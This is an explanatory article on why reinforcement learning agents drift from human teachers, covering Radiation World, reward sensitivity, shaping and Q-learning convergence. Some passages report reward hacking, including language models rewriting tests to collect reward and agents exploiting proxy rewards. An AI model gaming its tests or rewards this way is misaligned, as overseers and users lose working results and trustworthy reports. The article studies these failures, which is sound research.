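# Why reinforcement learning agents drift away from what their human teachers show them

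## The teacher, the agent and the reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person acts as a teacher and may show the agent what to do, tell it what to do next, or judge what it has just done. An agent with both a teacher and a reward may follow the teacher early in training and later settle on a different behaviour that earns more reward.

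In an everyday example from *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?*, a 2018 Georgia Tech news item, a buyer brings home a robot housekeeper that already cleans and tidies, though not quite as the buyer likes. The buyer has to teach it how to fold the clothes and put away the dishes. Whether such lessons last depends on how they combine with the reward the robot is also learning from. Samantha Krening, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, described this problem in *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), which introduced a new way for people to instruct an agent by voice.

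### States, actions and returns

At each step, the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. In a grid game, the state might be the agent's square, and the actions might be up, down, left and right. The action leads to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number, the reward, based on states and actions. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, the reward function, and a discount factor.

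The discount factor matters for how rewards add up. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Designers who want early rewards to count for more multiply each later reward by a higher power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ at 1, every reward counts in full, which is workable when episodes have a known length. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal. An agent that gets there in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84. The shorter route scores higher even though the reward function contains no term for speed.

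An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The expected return is an average over chance, since the same action can lead to different states. A policy is optimal only relative to a particular reward function, so a person may still dislike its behaviour.

Many algorithms find such a policy by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. Once an agent has accurate Q-values for the optimal policy, it can act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in every state. Krening's agents used Bayesian Q-learning, one such algorithm, which treats its Q-value estimates as uncertain.

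An agent needs to explore to get accurate values. If it always took the action with the best current estimate, it would learn nothing about the actions it passed over, so the algorithm makes it try some of those too, which sacrifices some short-term reward. This can be very slow. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that basic methods may need millions of samples to find an optimal policy, and a person who already understands the task can save the agent much of that exploration.

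### How people teach, and who writes the reward

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the behaviour for the agent to learn from, as when a pilot flies a plane. Action advice is an instruction about what to do next, such as "move left". Critique is a judgement of what the agent has just done, such as "good" or "bad".

Demonstrations, feedback and explanations require different levels of skill and effort from the teacher. Demonstrating how to fly a plane takes a pilot, but Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that a layperson can give useful positive or negative feedback. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) argue that giving a few sentences of explanation is less work for a teacher than demonstrating every possible situation or watching the agent closely enough to criticise it.

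Critique also carries less information per remark than advice. In a game with four possible moves, "move left" tells the agent which move to make, whereas "bad" rules out one move and leaves three. For her simulations, Krening wrote out the advised move for each situation and then converted this advice into critique, which was positive if the agent had made the advised move and negative otherwise.

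None of these forms of teaching has to change the reward function. Someone has to write that function before training can begin, and Taylor stresses that with current methods a human always writes it, not the agent. In Krening's experiments the researcher wrote it, which she says is also the case in most research on interactive training. The teachers in her experiments were novices, including a piano teacher and a lawyer, who could influence what the agent did but not what it was rewarded for.

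Arzate Cruz and Igarashi classify human feedback by the part of the learning algorithm it changes: the reward function, the policy, the exploration process, or the value function (the agent's running estimate of future reward). Only a change to the reward function alters the standard the algorithm uses to rank behaviours. A teacher using the other channels can push the agent towards certain actions, or send it to certain places early, but that standard stays as the researcher wrote it. A reward function is fixed in this sense if nothing the teacher does during training changes it.

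A researcher could in principle ask the teacher first. Taylor recommends something similar for commercial projects, where the people who know the job should help the engineers define the problem. This approach works only if those people are available before training starts and can express what they want in numbers, and neither is true of someone who buys a robot housekeeper.

### Radiation World

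Krening tested her method in Radiation World, a small grid game that runs in a Minecraft environment. There has been a radiation leak, and a man is injured and unable to move. The agent has to find him and bring him to the exit while avoiding the radiation. It can move up, down, left or right, and walls close off part of the map.

The shortest route to the exit takes 10 steps, five down and then five to the right. It runs directly beside the radiation and has a return of 102. A longer route keeps away from the radiation, takes 12 steps and has a return of 100. A teacher who prefers the longer route would tell the agent to go right, then down, then left to reach the injured man, and then immediately right again towards the exit. The two extra steps are the one step left and the step back.

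Krening reports these totals without the formula behind them. They suggest a penalty of one point per step, since two more steps lower the return by two points. Everything else in a successful episode would then be worth 112 points. This inference is natural, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe the same per-step penalty as part of the simplest grid-world setup, but two totals cannot determine a formula. A penalty of two points per step, plus a single two-point penalty for passing the leak, could produce the same totals.

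Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues write in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* that hazards carried penalties in the environment of a 2019 study by Krening and Karen Feigh. If Radiation World works the same way, walking into the radiation also carries a penalty, but the totals for two successful routes don't show how large it is.

The ranking does not depend on the formula. If the policy stays on whichever route the agent has started, "down" on the first square has a Q-value of 102 and "right" has a Q-value of 100. This two-point difference is the return gap, the amount by which the optimal behaviour outscores the behaviour the teacher wants.

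### Two goals for interactive training

Krening considers two possible purposes for interactive training. One is to shorten training by using human instruction as hints. The other is to let people who are not experts get a task done the way they want. Both sound like good teaching, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi include both faster learning and a better fit to the user's intentions among the purposes of feedback.

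Radiation World is an example of how the goals differ. Suppose a teacher sends the agent along the 12-step route. The agent reaches the injured man and the exit far sooner than it would have by wandering, which gives it a good return to improve on. If it keeps exploring, it can discover that going down first saves two steps and raises its return from 100 to 102.

On the first goal this is a complete success. The teacher's advice brought the agent quickly to the part of the map where the reward is, and the agent learned the rest itself. Krening and Feigh (2019) write in *Newtonian Action Advice*, the conference version of the same work, that if the aim is only to cut training time, there is no need to care about the nature of the learned policy. But if the teacher wanted the agent to stay away from the leak, the agent abandoned that lesson when it made the two-point improvement. This movement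 away from the behaviour that the teacher showed or asked for is drift, and it appears as progress on a learning curve that plots return against episodes.

Faster learning and obedience conflict only when there is a return gap. A teacher who says "down, then right" wants exactly what the reward function ranks highest, so for that teacher both lead to the same policy. How often a gap exists depends on how often people want something other than what the researcher's reward function ranks first.

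One might reply that a teacher who asks for the longer route has made a mistake, and that the agent is right to correct it. Some methods come close to assuming this. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that techniques for guiding exploration assume a user who can identify at least one near-optimal policy, meaning one near the top of the reward function's ranking. By that measure, the teacher in the example gives good hints but is off by two points.

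The reply is weak in this game because the map does not change and the teacher can see all of it. In *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of slides on the same research, Feigh and Krening also say that people usually know the correct and optimal solution. A person can see the short route and still not want an injured man carried past a radiation leak. The instruction to avoid the radiation is consistent with that preference, since it may mean keeping off the contaminated squares or keeping well away from them.

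The researcher could add a penalty for squares next to the leak. That would suit the cautious teacher, provided the researcher knew about the preference in advance, but not the next participant, who may think that speed matters more to an injured man than staying a few squares away from the leak. A fixed reward function that makes one route strictly better than the other will have a return gap for one of these two people.

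### Krening's four claims

Krening's argument, in the section of her paper that compares the two goals, contains four claims that can be true or false separately.

1. The policy that an agent learns is very sensitive to the reward function.
2. An agent with a reward function and a teacher may conform to the teacher's instructions at first, and eventually learn a policy that only maximises reward.
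3. The policy that results may be "very alien to a human mind": it completes the task efficiently, but in a way that makes little sense to a person.
4. The teacher may feel that the agent disregarded the instructions in the long run, and become frustrated and powerless.

Krening argues for the claims about sensitivity, fading conformity and alien behaviour from the way reinforcement learning works, without measuring them. No experiment in the paper changes the reward function to see how the policy responds, tracks an agent as it stops conforming to its teacher, or tests whether people can make sense of a policy trained on reward alone. The 2019 version repeats the argument almost word for word and adds no test of it. Only the claim about the teacher's feelings has related data, from questionnaires that 24 novices filled in after training two kinds of agent, but the questionnaires compared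 teaching methods with each other.

The runs on the two routes in Radiation World establish the size of the return gap, but they do not measure drift. Both totals come from simulated teachers working with Krening's own algorithm, which stores advice and keeps applying it, so the agent repeated its advised route in every episode. The sessions with real participants were not suited to detecting slow drift either, because people stopped training as soon as the agent performed as they intended or they had had enough.

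The game is an even worse example of alien behaviour. An alien policy is one that the teacher would not have chosen and cannot easily understand. The teacher would not have chosen the 10-step route, but anyone looking at the map can see why an agent would take it.

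## How small changes in a reward function change the best policy

Krening's claim that a learned policy is very sensitive to the reward function concerns the reward-policy map, which takes a reward function to its optimal policy. A slight change in the reward might change the optimal policy slightly, completely or not at all. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) works out when the policy changes smoothly and when it jumps. Xu splits the map into three steps: from the reward function to Q-values, from Q-values to the set of best actions in each state, and from those actions to a policy. The paper is about language models, but its main theorems apply to any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.

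### From rewards to Q-values

Small changes stay under control in the step from rewards to Q-values. An optimal Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, averaged over chance. This relation is the Bellman equation. Suppose a researcher rewrites the reward function so that no single reward moves by more than δ, and let Δ be the largest resulting change in any optimal Q-value. The immediate reward contributes at most δ to that change, and the next state's Q-value contributes at most γΔ. So Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, which rearranges to

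Δ ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

If no reward changes by more than δ, optimal Q-values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when γ is 0.99. They change by that much only if every reward shifts by the full δ in the same direction and the episode never ends. The formula doesn't work when γ is 1, because it divides by zero. If the length of the episode is known, the number of steps can replace 1/(1 − γ), so the return of a 10-step route changes by at most 10δ.

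A factor of a hundred is large, but halving the change in the reward still halves the most that any Q-value can move, so Q-values change continuously with the reward.

### From Q-values to a route

An optimal agent picks the highest-valued action, whether that action leads by a hundredth of a point or by fifty. Xu shows that a small enough change in the reward cannot make a clearly worse action optimal. Such a change can, however, break a tie, so that an action that used to be optimal no longer is.

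Suppose the researcher in Radiation World wants to discourage the agent from passing the leak and adds a total penalty of D to the short route. That route now returns 102 − D, and the longer one still returns 100.

| Penalty D | Short route | Long route | Best return | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 100 | 102 | short |
| 1.9 | 100.1 | 100 | 100.1 | short |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | tie |
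| 2.1 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | long |
| 10 | 92 | 100 | 100 | long |

Raising D from 0 to 1.9 leaves the agent's route unchanged, but a further increase to 2.1 changes the whole route, while lowering the best return only from 100.1 to 100.0.

The switch has little effect on return. If the agent kept to the short route after the researcher had raised D to 2.1, it would lose only 0.1 points. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) contains a general version of this result, a lemma that a policy optimal for one reward function remains near-optimal after a slight change to the rewards. Someone who follows only the learning curve could therefore miss a switch that is obvious to a teacher watching the agent carry an injured man past a radiation leak.

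Small errors spread over many steps can have the same effect as the penalty. Suppose each reward in the original game is off by up to e points in either direction. In the worst case, every step on the short route earns e too little and every step on the long route earns e too much. If the routes share no steps, the short route loses 10e and the long route gains 12e, so the two-point gap between them shrinks by 22e. Any error above 2/22, or about 0.091 points per step, can reverse their order.

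Krening's two routes can probably tolerate a little more error than this, because both end with the agent going right from the injured man to the exit, and an error on a shared step changes both totals equally. If the routes have five steps in common, the error has to exceed 2/12, or about 0.167 points, to change the best route. The sign of the errors matters even more. If every step's reward were too high by the same amount, the long route would gain only from its two extra steps, and the error would have to exceed a full point per step.

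### What happens at a tie

According to Xu's continuity theorem, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward function if every state has exactly one best action, both under that reward function and under all those close to it. In a game with four moves, a small enough change in the reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the best move cannot change gradually from "down" to "right".

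When two actions tie for best, the best policy does not always change continuously with the reward, and Xu's proof constructs a small reward change that makes it jump. In a state where "down" and "right" have equal Q-values and the policy picks "down", the proof raises the Q-value of "right" by a tiny amount ε and leaves any other tied actions unchanged. It then works backwards through the Bellman equation to find the reward function that has exactly these Q-values. This reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), but it makes "right" the only best action in that state, so the policy switches however small ε is.

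Choosing at random among tied actions does not remove the jump. If an agent flips a coin between two tied actions, the slightest advantage for one of them raises its probability from a half to 1. Xu measures the jump by the total probability that moves from some actions to others. With m tied actions it is (m − 1)/m, which is at least a half and reaches three quarters with four tied actions.

Researchers can also use this effect deliberately, by adding a small bonus or penalty that selects the behaviour they like from several that score equally well. Xu's example is a 2025 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck for controlling how long a language model reasons before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the model loses 0.0003 points for every token (a word or part of a word) that its reasoning runs over or under a requested length. The trained models learned to keep to the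 requested lengths. This shows a penalty shaping behaviour, but it is weak evidence that a tiny change in reward can abruptly change the best policy, because a response that is 1,000 tokens off target loses 0.3 points, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

### Smoothing the map with randomness

Xu also proves that the jumps disappear if the agent earns a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. Entropy measures how evenly a policy does this, and entropy regularisation adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where the Q-values include future entropy bonuses. If no reward changes by more than δ, the amount of probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

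δ / (2α(1 − γ))

If we treat the two routes in Radiation World as a single choice and ignore the bonuses collected along the way, an agent with α at 1 takes the short route 52.5% of the time when D is 1.9 and 47.5% of the time when D is 2.1. The change in D that previously caused a complete switch now lowers the probability of taking the short route by five percentage points.

The drawback is that the agent often does something other than what scores best. In the original game, where the short route leads by two points, the same agent would still take the long route about 12% of the time. Lowering α to 0.1 almost eliminates those detours, but it also brings back most of the abrupt change in policy, since moving D from 1.9 to 2.1 now cuts the share of short routes from 73% to 27%. Xu acknowledges that such a policy may produce less decisive outputs and give some probability to flawed answers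 whose value is close to the best. It would also be an odd compromise for a teacher who wanted one of the two routes, because the agent would choose between them at random, favoring the one that scores higher.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) independently supports the stabilising effect of entropy, arguing that training with an entropy bonus protects an agent against certain changes in its rewards and in how its environment behaves. The paper also raises the concern that this set of changes could be vanishingly small, which would make the guarantee empty. Xu's formula has a similar weakness when α is small or γ is close to 1, because it then allows such a large shift in probability that it rules out very little.

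### How often a small change matters

When every state has a single best action, a small enough change in the reward function leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this using the action gap, the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions in a state. A small change in the reward function can change the best action only in states where this gap is small.

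Combining Xu's bound with the action gap gives a safety margin for reward changes. Two Q-values can approach each other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), so a best action with gap g stays best as long as δ is below g(1 − γ)/2. For a gap of two points and γ at 0.99, the best action is guaranteed to stay the same if each reward changes by less than 0.01. This limit is much lower than the 0.091 in Radiation World because it allows for errors that accumulate over roughly a hundred steps, whereas the routes there take 10 and 12.

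Geometry helps explain why the best policy can stay the same as the reward function gradually changes, then suddenly switch. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of these coordinates weighted by the rewards. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that makes no random choices. Maximising return means going as far as possible in the direction set by the reward function, which leads to a corner. If the direction turns a little, the same corner is usually still the furthest. Past a critical angle, in the paper's words, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

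Exact ties between policies are common under the simple, round-number reward functions that people tend to write, but they would almost never occur if every reward were drawn at random from a continuous range. On an open grid with a one-point penalty per step, an agent can make five moves down and five moves right in 252 different orders, all with the same return. Xu argues that language generation is full of ties because many wordings are equally valid, and that rewards which check only the final answer create even more.

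Whether these ties matter depends on what the teacher cares about. Most people wouldn't mind which of the 252 paths a robot took across an empty room, but they would if some of those paths crossed a wet floor.

Little research directly measures how often a small change in reward alters the best policy. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024), which presents agents that adapt to new tasks without further training, describes the relation between tasks and optimal policies as mostly continuous with sparse discontinuities. The researchers add that one could contrive exceptions but that they don't see them in practice. Their observation is useful because they regularly work with varied reward functions, but they did not count the discontinuities.

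Karwowski and colleagues counted how often optimising an imperfect reward function first raises the true return and then lowers it. They generated grid worlds, random decision processes and tree-shaped ones, drew two random reward functions for each, and blended the pair in varying proportions to get a series of imperfect stand-ins for the true reward. They then optimised each stand-in increasingly hard. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the others, the wrong reward function did no damage of this kind. The figure does not measure how often the optimal policy jumped, because a policy can change without causing a fall in true return.

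The numerical size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Multiplying every reward in Radiation World by ten gives totals of 1,020 and 1,000 but leaves the agent on the same route. Conversely, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows how to construct two reward functions that are arbitrarily close in value but rank policies in opposite orders. The construction scales a reward function down almost to nothing, pairs it with its negative, and adds the same large potential-based shaping term to both. This kind of extra reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

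A designer who knows which behaviour they want can move the reward function away from a tie. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which studies how one party can set rewards to steer another, proves that a suitable reward function with a margin around it produces the same outcome after any change smaller than the margin. For a teacher who wants the long route, setting D to 2.1 makes that route better by 0.1 points, and setting it to 10 makes it better by 8. Both penalties produce the same behaviour, but the larger one would still produce it after fairly large changes to the other rewards.

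"Very sensitive" is too strong as a general description, but it fits reward functions under which the best policies earn nearly the same total reward. It also fits long tasks better than short ones, because small errors add up over more steps. In Krening's own example, totals of about a hundred differ by two points, which is close enough for modest errors to matter.

### Xu's perturbation experiments

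Xu tested the idea on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, a large language model that handles both text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and a separate reward model scored the answers to each kind. Xu trained two versions on the same data in the same proportions, but slightly modified the safety reward model for one of them. The two versions performed differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks that were unlike the training data. Xu calls the shifts "significant and widespread" and plots the scores, but does not say how large the modification was.

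A third version used the original reward models, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This version's performance also differed substantially from that of the first.

These experiments are compatible with the theory, but they don't test it closely. Without knowing the size of the reward change, we can't tell whether a small change had a large effect. Two versions of the safety reward model are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change. Xu did not check whether the affected answers had been close to a tie. Removing prompts changes the training data but not the reward models.

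Some of the differences between the versions could be due to chance. Xu does not report repeating any of the three training runs with a different random seed, and notes that results commonly vary from one run to the next. The training also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policies were not the pure reward maximisers that the discontinuity results describe.

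The paper's abstract presents the experiments as validation of the framework, but according to an appendix, the work lacks systematic empirical validation of its quantitative predictions. The appendix is more accurate. The theorems follow from the mathematics and do not depend on the experiments, but it is still unknown how much of the erratic behaviour of real systems comes from ties.

### Abrupt changes while the reward stays the same

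Before Xu's paper, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had documented sudden changes of behaviour in agents with badly specified rewards. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each different from the true reward, for four environments: simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, and the Atari game Riverraid. Under five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

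In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer.

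Pan and colleagues kept each proxy fixed and changed the agent, mainly by increasing the number of parameters in its network by two to four orders of magnitude. In some environments they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. A fixed proxy has the same optimal policy however large the network is, so the experiment does not test Krening's claim about sensitivity. The most likely explanation for the sudden change is that the stronger agents found better-scoring behaviour that the weaker ones had not.

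Later experiments on language models also found abrupt changes during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models on programming problems where they could try to earn reward by rewriting the tests. For roughly the first 10 training steps, the models tried this and failed. They then turned to solving the problems properly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded. Both models went through the same three phases in five runs with different random seeds. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward leveled off when two models began cheating and dropped when two others did.

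These results are more relevant to drift than to sensitivity. They show that an agent's behaviour can change quickly while the reward function stays the same, and that good behaviour midway through training does not guarantee good behaviour later.

### Preferences that the reward leaves out

Several of the failures that Pan and colleagues describe would have occurred even if small changes in the reward function had left the best policy unchanged. In the glucose simulation, the agent was trained to minimise a measure of health risk, but the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. The training reward left out the price of insulin, so the agent had no reason to save money, and a small adjustment to the risk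 measure would not have given it one.

Xu's theorem about such omissions defines the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. A policy that is optimal for the training reward is always suboptimal for the true reward if the agent can reach a state where some action ties for best under the training reward and would do better than the current policy on the missing part. Taking that action would increase the true reward without reducing the training reward.

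The original Radiation World shows that leaving a preference out of the reward can matter even when no actions tie. Suppose the teacher values keeping away from the leak at w points. Under the full reward, the long route is worth 100 + w and the short route is worth 102, so the long route is better whenever w exceeds 2. The training reward omits w, so under it the short route is better by two points, and the agent will take it whether the teacher's preference is worth 3 points or 300. Xu's theorem doesn't cover this case, because "right" and "down" don't tie on the first square, but the result is just as bad for the teacher.

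An experiment by Tingchen Fu and colleagues (2025) shows what can happen when a reward omits something. They used reinforcement learning to train four language models to reason correctly, then measured how well the models followed other instructions in the same requests. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, while the share of responses that satisfied every constraint in the request fell from 15.95% to 10.48%. The other three models changed in the same directions, but the share satisfying every constraint fell less, by between about half a point and two points. Xu, who discusses the experiment, attributes the decline to a reward that counted correct answers and left out the constraints, which is enough to explain the decline without any small change in the reward.

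Sensitivity and omission need different remedies. If the researcher has included the teacher's preference but set D at 1.9 when it should be 2.1, a slightly larger penalty puts the agent on the right route, and entropy regularisation would reduce the effect of the error. If the preference is missing altogether, someone has to add it to the reward function, because entropy regularisation only makes the agent deviate at random from the highest-reward route, and a wider margin makes the unwanted behaviour harder to change.

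## How a teacher's early influence fades under a fixed reward

A teacher in Radiation World can at first get the agent to take the long route, even though the short route scores higher. Krening claims that this early conformity may fade. The strongest support for her claim is a theorem about Q-learning, the algorithm that her agents' Bayesian Q-learning builds on.

### The convergence theorem

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each action in each state. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates a single entry:

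new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q in s′)

The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the whole table converges, with probability 1, to the true Q-values of the optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

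The starting values can be anything. With that sequence of learning rates, an entry's starting value has a weight of 1/(n + 1) after n updates, so 99 updates reduce it to 1%. The starting values of other states also affect the entry through the highest Q in s′, but further updates dilute those too.

In their proof, Watkins and Dayan picture the agent's experience as a deck of cards. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. The bottom card holds the starting values, and new cards go on top. To value an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action, then flips a coin weighted by that card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. If the player reaches the bottom card,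 they receive the starting value and the game ends. As the deck grows, the chance of getting near the bottom within a given number of moves falls towards zero.

The final table also doesn't depend on who chose the actions. The update uses the highest Q in the next state, whatever the agent does there, so a step the teacher ordered and a step the agent took at random provide the same kind of evidence. Singh et al. distinguish off-policy methods such as Q-learning from on-policy methods, which learn only from the actions the agent goes on to take. If a teacher keeps overriding an on-policy agent, the agent learns the value of its behaviour with the overrides included.

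When the teacher leaves after the first hour, the entire effect of the teaching on a Q-learning agent's estimates is in its table. Those entries become the starting values for later learning, and the theorem applies from then on as if training had just begun. Watkins and Dayan also extend the result to tasks without discounting, provided that the agent is certain to reach an end state eventually.

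### What remains of demonstrations, advice and critique

Suppose a designer turns a demonstration of the long route into starting values, with "right" at 100 and "down" at 0 on the first square. The agent goes right, as the teacher wanted, and tries "down" only when it explores. For simplicity, suppose it has already learned the correct values further along the short route, so every try of "down" gives a target of 102. With learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the estimate for "down" after n tries is 102 × n/(n + 1). It reaches 100 on the fiftieth try and passes it on the fifty-first, so the agent switches to the short route.

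Advice that steers exploration affects which entries the agent fills in first. A teacher who says "right" at the start saves the agent a lot of wandering but doesn't lower the value of "down". The influence lasts only if the teacher, or a rule acting for the teacher, stops the agent from trying "down" often enough to learn its value. Krening's method does this by applying its stored advice every time, so the agent doesn't meet the condition of trying every action infinitely often on squares where it has advice.

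The effect of a teacher's critique depends on how the algorithm uses it. If the algorithm turns "bad" into a permanent penalty, it changes the reward function, and the agent converges to the best policy under the new one. If the penalties stop when the teacher leaves, the agent then learns only from the original rewards, and the effect of the old penalties fades along with the other starting values. An algorithm can also use critique to choose actions without changing the rewards, as Policy Shaping does.

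A teacher whose preferred behaviour ties for best is in a better position, because the reward gives the agent no reason to abandon it.

### Bonuses that cancel along the route

Teachers and designers often want to reward progress as well as success. The extra reward they add for this, called a shaping reward, can teach an agent the wrong behavior. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its shaping reward seemed reasonable, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

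Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and a step from state s to state s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Over a route of T steps, the discounted bonuses are

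(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle of the route appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

In Radiation World, a cautious teacher might give a potential of 5 to the squares that the long route uses to get around the leak, and 0 to all the others. Without discounting, the agent gains 5 points when it enters those squares, gets nothing while it moves between them, and loses 5 when it leaves, so the long route still returns 100 and the short route 102. A different potential for the starting square would raise or lower both totals equally. The teacher can't close the two-point gap with any choice of potentials, because both routes start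 on the same square and end at the same exit.

If the designer discounts rewards, the potential of the exit has to be zero. Behboudian and colleagues point out that the final term does not disappear by itself in tasks with an end. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of −200 at the exit, that term would subtract about 180.9 points from a 10-step route and about 177.3 from a 12-step route. The 3.6-point difference is enough to reverse a two-point lead for the shorter route.

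Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. A designer who wants a guarantee that bonuses never change the best policy therefore has to give up bonuses that could make the long route optimal.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potentials makes the same updates throughout as one that receives these bonuses. The convergence argument about initial Q-values therefore applies to the bonuses too. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cautions that the two methods affect learning identically only under unrealistically strict conditions, such as an identical sequence of samples. Even an ideal potential, equal to each state's true optimal value, may not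 speed up learning much. In tests on a 25-by-25 grid, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the benefit depended on the agent's initial Q-values. Both cautions concern how quickly the agent reaches the optimal policy.

### Why some researchers want the influence to vanish

Many people would find it hard to express advice as a potential. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that experts find it much more natural to reward whatever actions they like. Behboudian and colleagues want a method that accepts such advice, speeds up learning when the advice is good, and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The last requirement means the teacher's influence on the final policy must vanish wherever it conflicts with the reward.

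Behboudian and colleagues first showed that an existing method, dynamic potential-based advice, failed this requirement. The method, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2015, learns a potential from the teacher's rewards while the agent trains. Its inventors claimed that it could not change the optimal policy if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The changing potential biases the Q-values at every step, so starting it at zero isn't enough. They then tested the method on a two-by-two grid with a simulated adviser that rewarded every move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with extra exploration. A corrected version did, but when the advice was good, it learned more slowly than an agent with no adviser.

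Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns its Q-values and, separately, a value for each action based on the advice. It multiplies the advice value by a weight, adds the result to the Q-value, and picks the action with the highest total. The weight starts at 1 and falls to zero. On the small grid, the agent did best when the weight reached zero after 5 episodes for bad advice and after 50 for good advice. The researchers knew which advice was good when they chose these speeds, but a designer with a real teacher would not know that in advance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, accepts both the criticism of the older method and the guarantee for the new one.

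The requirement makes sense because novices make mistakes, and a rescue robot shouldn't keep making a wrong turn because its first teacher misread the map. But Behboudian and colleagues call advice good if it can be expected to speed up learning, for example by rewarding optimal actions more often than others, and they define "optimal" by the researcher's reward function. On the first square of Radiation World, one teacher might say "right" out of concern for the injured man, and another might say it after confusing left and right. Both recommend the same action, which has a lower Q-value, so a method that removes the second teacher's error also removes the first teacher's preference.

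### Policy Shaping

One of the two kinds of agent that Krening's participants trained learned from critique through Policy Shaping. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, without converting them into rewards. For each action in a state, Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels. The consistency C is the probability that a label is correct. If exactly one action is best, the feedback policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

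C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

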